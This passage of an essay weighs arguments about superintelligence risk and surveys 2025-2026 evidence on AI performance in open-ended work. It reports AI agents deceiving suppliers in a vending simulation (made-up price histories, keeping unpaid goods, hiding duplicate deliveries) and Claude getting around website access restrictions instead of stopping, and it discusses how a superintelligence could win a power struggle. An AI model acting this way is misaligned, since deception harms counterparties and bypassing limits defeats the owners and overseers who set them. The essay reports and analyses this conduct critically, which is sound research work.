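Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), object that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. The conclusion that people would lose control of a superintelligence assumes, they say, that it has general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. But they find Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider a foolish goal, while one with only instrumental intelligence might not escape our control. The two claims can't jointly support the conclusion if each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence".

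Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, replied the same year that a machine could think about its goals without changing them. It would need some standard to evaluate a new goal, and it would naturally use the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to count sand would reject another goal because adopting it would lead to less counting, even if the machine understood every argument in moral philosophy.

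Müller and Cannon could answer that anyone who really understood those arguments would be moved by them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can sincerely judge something wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. However, a machine needs only to know what people think is wrong to get what it wants from them. Con artists often know well what their victims consider fair, and use that knowledge to cheat them.

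A machine can also rethink a problem thoroughly without rethinking its final goal. In Yang and colleagues' tests, AI agents often worked out that a customer had asked for the wrong thing, but they did so to serve the customer better. A sand-counting machine could give up on building its own boats and take over a shipping company, even though its only goal was still to count sand. Instrumental intelligence of this kind includes a good deal of framing, and it may be enough for the argument's second step. If so, "intelligence" can have the same meaning throughout the argument. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could do serious damage if people design or use it badly.

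### Winning in the contexts that matter

If the critics are right that intelligence always belongs to some context, the argument's first step has no single meaning. The argument's supporters can replace that step with the narrower claim that engineers can build a system far better than people at the activities through which people gain and keep power. These include persuading others, making money, breaking into computers, developing weapons and running large organisations. The system wouldn't have to be better at raising children or finding its way around an unfamiliar kitchen. It could have all the odd gaps in ability that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect and still win a struggle for power, unless its opponents could exploit one of those gaps.

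The second step also becomes narrower. A system that excels at persuasion will do well in conflicts that depend on persuasion, which is almost true by definition. So people can believe superintelligence is dangerous without believing in a universal scale of intelligence, a neutral standpoint or a mind that works equally well everywhere.

But the narrower argument needs more evidence. Someone who believes in one general ability can treat an AI's mathematical proofs as a sign that it will soon be formidable at politics. Without that belief, the proofs are weak evidence of political skill, and researchers have to test each activity separately. Good's intelligence explosion raises the same problem, because it begins with a machine that is better than people at one activity, designing machines. If each new machine is better only at designing its successor, the explosion produces very good AI researchers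 and nothing else. It poses a wider threat only if the improved designs are also better at learning other things.

People can also change the contexts. A bank can require customers to confirm large payments in person, and a city can count votes on paper. But organisations often move work online to save money. When a council does this with its payments, records and meetings, more of its work becomes text and code, which current AI systems handle better than physical work.

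### A normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They reject the picture of AI as a rival species, and argue that people owe their power more to technology than to the intelligence of their brains. If so, an AI should be compared with people who have AI too, rather than with people who have no tools.

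They also think a machine could far outperform trained people in few activities besides games like chess. In forecasting political events, for example, much of the error may be unavoidable. Suppose the hospital's managers predict the number of resignations each year with an average error of 12, and the best possible forecast from the available information would have an average error of 10. A superintelligence that used only that information could reduce the average error by at most 2. If it also interviewed the nurses, it would have new information and that limit would change.

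Even a very capable AI may take a long time to have much effect. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. Productivity rose only after owners rearranged whole buildings around the new production lines, which took decades. Hospitals also have laws, contracts and habits that can't be changed quickly. These delays are a strong reason to expect slow change where people decide how to use AI. They are less reassuring about a system that acts without permission, because an AI that breaks into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital to adopt a new method.

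Genewein and colleagues mention that AI may be a normal technology, but think it could spread quickly as it becomes cheaper. They conservatively estimate that the cost of computing for a given AI task falls to a quarter each year, so a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 of it in six years. They conclude that even if AI never became more capable than it is now, much more mental work would become cheap enough to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this estimate and still expect hospitals to take years to reorganise.

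Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with experts who are limited to the technology of 2010. They chose an early date because people could otherwise keep up with any machine by first building an equally good one. But in a real conflict, the system's opponents would have current technology, including other AI systems. A system could therefore meet the definition without being able to overpower anyone, so the definition is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tools. The danger would depend on how far ahead of the other AI systems it was, and whether they worked for people or with it.

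### Neither omniscient nor omnipotent

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Some come from physics, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Others come from logic and mathematics, such as Turing's halting problem and the many problems that take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. A superintelligence would also have to work with incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements, wait for the results of experiments it couldn't simulate accurately, and use time, energy and materials to build anything.

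Some of these limits would matter much more to the city than others. Light crosses ten kilometres in about 33 millionths of a second, so the speed limit on signals would hardly delay an AI redesigning the hospital. Worst-case results about computation may not matter much either, because approximate solutions are often good enough. The need to wait and the lack of knowledge are more serious limits. The AI could plan three clinics in an afternoon, but construction would still take months, and better planning would not speed up patients' recovery. Kelly calls the mistaken belief that thought alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He believes that even a superintelligence would need many slow experiments to learn how to cure disease.

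This is a good reply to people who expect a superintelligence to cure everything within days, but a weaker reply to the argument about power, because people have to wait for experiments and builders too. Yudkowsky calls the general mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and gives the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still kill someone standing near it in a fireproof suit. A limit protects people only if it holds the machine back more than it holds them back. The need for physical work currently does this, because people control most of the world's factories, vehicles and building sites. They will lose some of that protection if they hand these over to AI.

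Genewein and colleagues admit that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could stop people ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate. No known law of physics forbids a cure for ageing, but researchers don't know how many years of experiments it would take to find one.

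## How AI systems do on open-ended practical work

The performance of current AI systems gives some evidence of how well an AI would handle the city's hospital, which the laws of physics don't settle. If openness makes problems hard for machines, AI should do worse when people define less of the problem in advance. Researchers and companies have tested AI on tasks ranging from mathematical conjectures, whose terms have been exact for decades, to running shops with real customers.

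### Famous conjectures

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form two equilateral triangles that share a side, which gives five such pairs. Erdős thought that for large *n* the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, but the model proved that it can grow faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

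By July, someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns rules that use polynomials to move points to new positions. Near each point, such a rule stretches or shrinks volumes by some factor. The conjecture was that if this factor is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial rule can always move the points back. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Fields medalist Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. In November, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again with the help of AI. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out.

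All three problems were extremely hard, but they were less open-ended than the council's because people had already specified exactly what would count as an answer. A proof or counterexample either meets that standard or doesn't. Generations of mathematicians had also decided that the Riemann hypothesis mattered more than countless other mathematical statements, and AI companies then took up the famous problems. The results show that machines can do more than routine calculation. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would have thought of asking Erdős's question, or known that it was worth asking.

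In September, twenty-five Fields medallists made a related complaint in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could do it without new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. A company that rushes to announce a solution skips most of this work. The medallists add that years of training teach people to formulate new questions, which they may not learn to do if a machine supplies the answers.

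The declaration came a week after AI had solved another of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. Over 7,000 people had signed it a week later, when Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to learn to interpret AI's output in the same way.

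The medallists object that AI companies are pursuing the number of famous problems solved, which they can count, instead of a purpose that has no agreed test. They don't claim that AI is incapable of understanding. The council would make the same mistake as the companies if it judged its hospital by how early patients went home. So even mathematics has an open part, deciding what to prove and what the proof is for, which the year's most impressive results hardly test.

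### Longer tasks with a checkable result

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the probability is 1/2. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and β is 1 (an invented value). The model then completes 80% of tasks that take a person 6 hours 45 minutes, and only 20% of those that take 108 hours. A user who needs reliable results should therefore expect them only on much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests.

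Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest time horizon figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The models also usually matched or beat skilled people in direct comparisons on programming and optimisation tasks.

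In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

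The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, some of which come from only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon of 10 hours might really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

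Before the models started, people had written each task, supplied the files and built the test that decides whether the result is correct. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports an even clearer case, in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve scientific programs that already worked. Opus 5.5 beat the experts' versions of 86 of 100 programs in tests that the agents couldn't see. Nobody asked whether the programs were worth improving, or whether the scientists needed different ones.

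Checkable tasks also suit the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. If a computer can grade the answers, this process can be repeated millions of times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

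METR (2026) also evaluated an unreleased model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged it a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. It relied mainly on a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was unsure.

### Work that people have to judge

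Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that no computer can mark. In one, a model designed a new AI evaluation for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the design. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A year earlier, METR had rated the models' designs "clearly below the bar", but newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

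Less is decided in advance in these tasks, but some things still are. METR's staff, for example, had already decided that they wanted an evaluation. In the philosophical task, an AI does well only if its scores agree with somebody's ratings, so an original and correct judgement could count as a mistake. METR (2026) had also included rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used in September, when it had ten working days to test Opus 5.5. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR has only a few such tasks and that most human completion times in the new set are estimates. This makes it hard to say how fast models are improving at this kind of work.

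GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers many more professions. Experienced people in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared an AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which was which. At first, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 48% of the time. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

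A month after GDPval, researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The average project had taken 29 hours. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

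Those first scores are over a year old, a long time at METR's rate of doubling, so they don't show what current systems can do, but the difference between them is still informative. In the same autumn, AI scored near 50% on one test and near zero on the other. Openness can't explain much of that difference, because both tests used written briefs and human judges. The freelance projects were longer, and many required videos, drawings or three-dimensional models, which the agents of the time often delivered incomplete or in files that wouldn't open.

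In one experiment, OpenAI shortened GDPval's instructions to less than half their original length, so that GPT-5 had to work out more of the context, and it did worse. A full brief tells an AI which files matter, who will read the result and what form it should take. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped when he saw his questioner relax. An expert's brief is legitimate help, unlike the questioner's cue, but a test that always provides a brief can't show how an AI would manage without one.

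### Research inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish records of ordinary work by their own agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so they do most of the framing before the AI starts work.

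OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", on 18 November. The results are uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to inference (running a finished model).

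That order fits poorly with the view that openness is the main obstacle. The agents did much better at checking training runs than at inference code. Checking a run seems fairly open, because it requires noticing whatever might be going wrong, while inference code either works at the required speed or doesn't. Some work is hard because it is intricate, and it stays hard even when the goal is stated precisely.

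In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam uses the companies' records to challenge METR's chart. He looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives Naam's figures as about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's chart for comparable models are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, because benchmark builders naturally choose tasks that a computer can mark.

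The comparison has weaknesses. Naam didn't have METR results for the same models, so he estimated them from Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, in which case failing them wouldn't show that AI is worse than people.

METR and the companies may also measure task length differently. An engineer who has looked after a program for five years might repair it in 16 minutes, while a skilled stranger might need a whole day, mostly to find out how the program works and why the team built it that way. If METR times strangers and the companies time insiders, the same repair would count as a long task in METR's data and a short one in the companies' data. Part of Naam's gap would then reflect how much the insiders know about their surroundings. Critics of the context-free picture could fairly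 cite this as support, though it would suggest that the agents lack information more than ability.

### Forecasts and advice

The council will also want to know what would happen under each plan, and researchers can compare AI forecasts with those of the best people. They often use the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores 0.01, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

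Even a model that beats superforecasters is answering questions that somebody else wrote. A question such as "Will more than 30 nurses resign by 31 March?" specifies a date and an exact condition. Before asking it, a hospital's managers have to suspect that resignations are the main danger, which might instead be a supplier about to go bankrupt.

Trials of AI advice come closer to the council's position, because the person seeking help has to describe the problem. In one, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult a language model, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People who consulted the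 same models named one in under 35% of cases, no better than the other group.

The medical knowledge was available in both arrangements, but when ordinary people used the models, they had to decide which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe. They often left out something important that a good doctor would have asked about, and the models, which date from 2024, frequently didn't ask. Newer models may ask more, but the result shows that a model's score on fully described cases can be a poor guide to the value of its advice.

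Business advice can go wrong in a similar way. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor they could message on their phones. On average it made no difference to their results, but owners who were doing well before the trial gained about 15% and those who were doing badly lost about 8%. The researchers suspected that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems. If so, the people who most needed help with framing got the least from the mentor.

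### Running a business

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, though staff could still talk them into bad deals.

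PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* journalists persuaded the AI running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Shopkeepers rarely face a room full of customers trying to ruin them for a story. Still, a human shopkeeper would have noticed what the journalists were doing, while the AI had to work out from their messages alone that they weren't ordinary customers.

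Andon Labs also has a simulated version, in which nobody can invent a new way to cheat the shopkeeper. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a vending machine to run for a simulated year and scores it by its bank balance at the end. GPT-6 Astra came first in September with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three more models, each of which started with $500 and ran the business six times:

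| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Opus 5.5 had the best results in Yang and colleagues' tests with misguided customers, but it made less money than the older Opus 5 in Andon Labs' test. The margin of error for Opus 5 was about $2,100, so the difference may be due to chance. When Andon Labs launched its test, it estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, four times what the best of these models made.

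All three new models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. None of this reduced their scores. Andon Labs had fixed the business, the goal and the measure of success, and that measure didn't include honesty. The owner of a real shop would probably care about honesty, if only because suppliers talk to one another.

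In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems have to think of a business themselves and run it with real money. Their ideas include same-day funeral programmes, overnight translation and a business called Santa Picked Up. At one count, eight of the businesses had made 11 sales between them and lost $1,142. AI systems do much better on Vending-Bench, which gives them a business to run. But the two tests differ in many other ways. For example, real customers are harder to find than simulated ones. Most people's business ideas fail too, so Andon Labs would need a group of human founders with the same budget to show that the AI systems' ideas were unusually bad.

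It has also put AI agents in charge of real premises. In Stockholm, it gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a successful start. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 and has done badly. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a September report that the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow* (2026) reported that the shop's AI manager had dismissed an employee in August.

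Barmann says the shop has no clear purpose except as marketing for Andon Labs. If he is right, it could lose money every month and still be worth running, because each odd decision gets the company into the news. The example shows how much our judgment of open-ended work depends on whose purposes we use. We could learn little about AI managers in general from two successful cafés or failed shops.

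### Restrictions on real websites

An agent can also misjudge what it is allowed to do. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. For example, it submitted a form it shouldn't have and got around limits on data access. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the effects minimal and has cut off live web access during its internal evaluations.

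If Claude mistook a restriction for a technical fault and carried on, it framed the situation wrongly, because it treated something outside the limits of its task as part of the task. If it recognised that the owner wanted to keep it out, the same action came from a fault in its values, or at least in how much weight it gave to the owner's wishes.

Researchers could try to separate the two. They might first describe the restriction to the model without giving it a task, and ask whether the owner would object to someone bypassing it. If the model answers no, it doesn't understand restrictions of this kind. If it answers yes, it may still overlook the objection while working on a task, as models overlooked the car at the car wash. The researchers could then add a sentence to the task saying that the restriction is deliberate. If the model now stops, it had needed a reminder, but if it continues,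 the problem is with its values.

The vending machines are a clearer case. A model that makes up a price history must have some idea that it is false, so Opus 5.5 didn't simply overlook a fact. But it may have regarded the exercise as a game, in which bluffing a supplier is no worse than bluffing at poker. That would again be a mistake about the situation, though a convenient one for a model whose only goal was to make money. Framing and values are hard to separate here because what an agent wants affects how it sees its situation, as when people tell themselves that everyone exaggerates on expenses claims.

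The council would need to worry about both faults. Suppose its AI is investigating why nurses are leaving and can't open their personnel files, which would probably improve its advice. Nobody told it to respect the files' confidentiality, because everyone who works at the hospital takes that for granted. Even the leading models in Yang and colleagues' tests often missed such unstated constraints, and an agent under pressure to finish has a reason not to look for them.

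### A limit or a lag

AI systems tend to do worse when people define less of the task in advance, though length, intricacy and unfamiliar file formats also matter. One interpretation is that this reflects a real limit. Developers have improved models fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answers, and nobody can grade a million attempts at a hospital plan. If skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other work, more training of the same kind will make models better at mathematics and programming but leave them mediocre at giving advice.

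The other reading is that AI systems are improving at open-ended work too, but later. METR's ratings of the evaluation designs rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year, and GDPval scores rose from 48% to 83% in six months. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, told *MIT Technology Review* that he wasn't surprised models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that researchers need to do much more work to understand why. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to stay hard to establish.

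A widening gap is consistent with both readings. Faisal reports Naam's finding that the difference between forecasts and the companies' own records has roughly tripled since June. Suppose the horizon on checkable tasks doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on messy ones every 7.2 months. After a year, the first would have grown about 10-fold and the second about 3.2-fold, so the ratio between them would have more than tripled even though both had improved. At the slower rate, an agent that can now manage 16 minutes of messy work would reach 40 hours in a little over four years. If there were a real limit, progress on the messy work would level off.

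To tell them apart, researchers could give the same practical problems to several generations of models in two versions. The full version would state the real problem, the constraints and the test of success. The open version would contain only what a customer or a council might say at the start, with the other facts available to anyone who looked for them. Skilled people who didn't know the cases would attempt both versions too, because they also do worse when nobody has explained the problem. For each group, the cost of openness is

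*C* = score on the full version − score on the open version.

Suppose people score 0.80 when the problem is stated for them and 0.68 when it isn't, so that *C*, the difference, is 0.12. Suppose this year's model scores 0.75 and 0.45, so that its *C* is 0.30. If later models score 0.85 and 0.65, then 0.92 and 0.80, their *C* has fallen to 0.12, and the larger gap was a lag. If they score 0.85 and 0.46, then 0.92 and 0.47, they have barely improved when the problem isn't stated, and the limit is real for that way of building AI. Yang and colleagues have made a comparison of this kind for only one generation of models, so it can show a gap but not whether the gap is shrinking.

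The problems would have to be new each time, or developers could train models on the answers. Scoring is harder, because an expert who decides in advance what the real problem was can miss a better description that only the AI thought of, or give the AI credit for agreeing with the expert's mistake. Researchers could reduce this danger by following real cases for several years and asking each group affected by a decision, such as nurses, patients and taxpayers, to judge it separately. The groups might well disagree about which adviser did better, and the researchers should then publish the separate verdicts without averaging them into one score.
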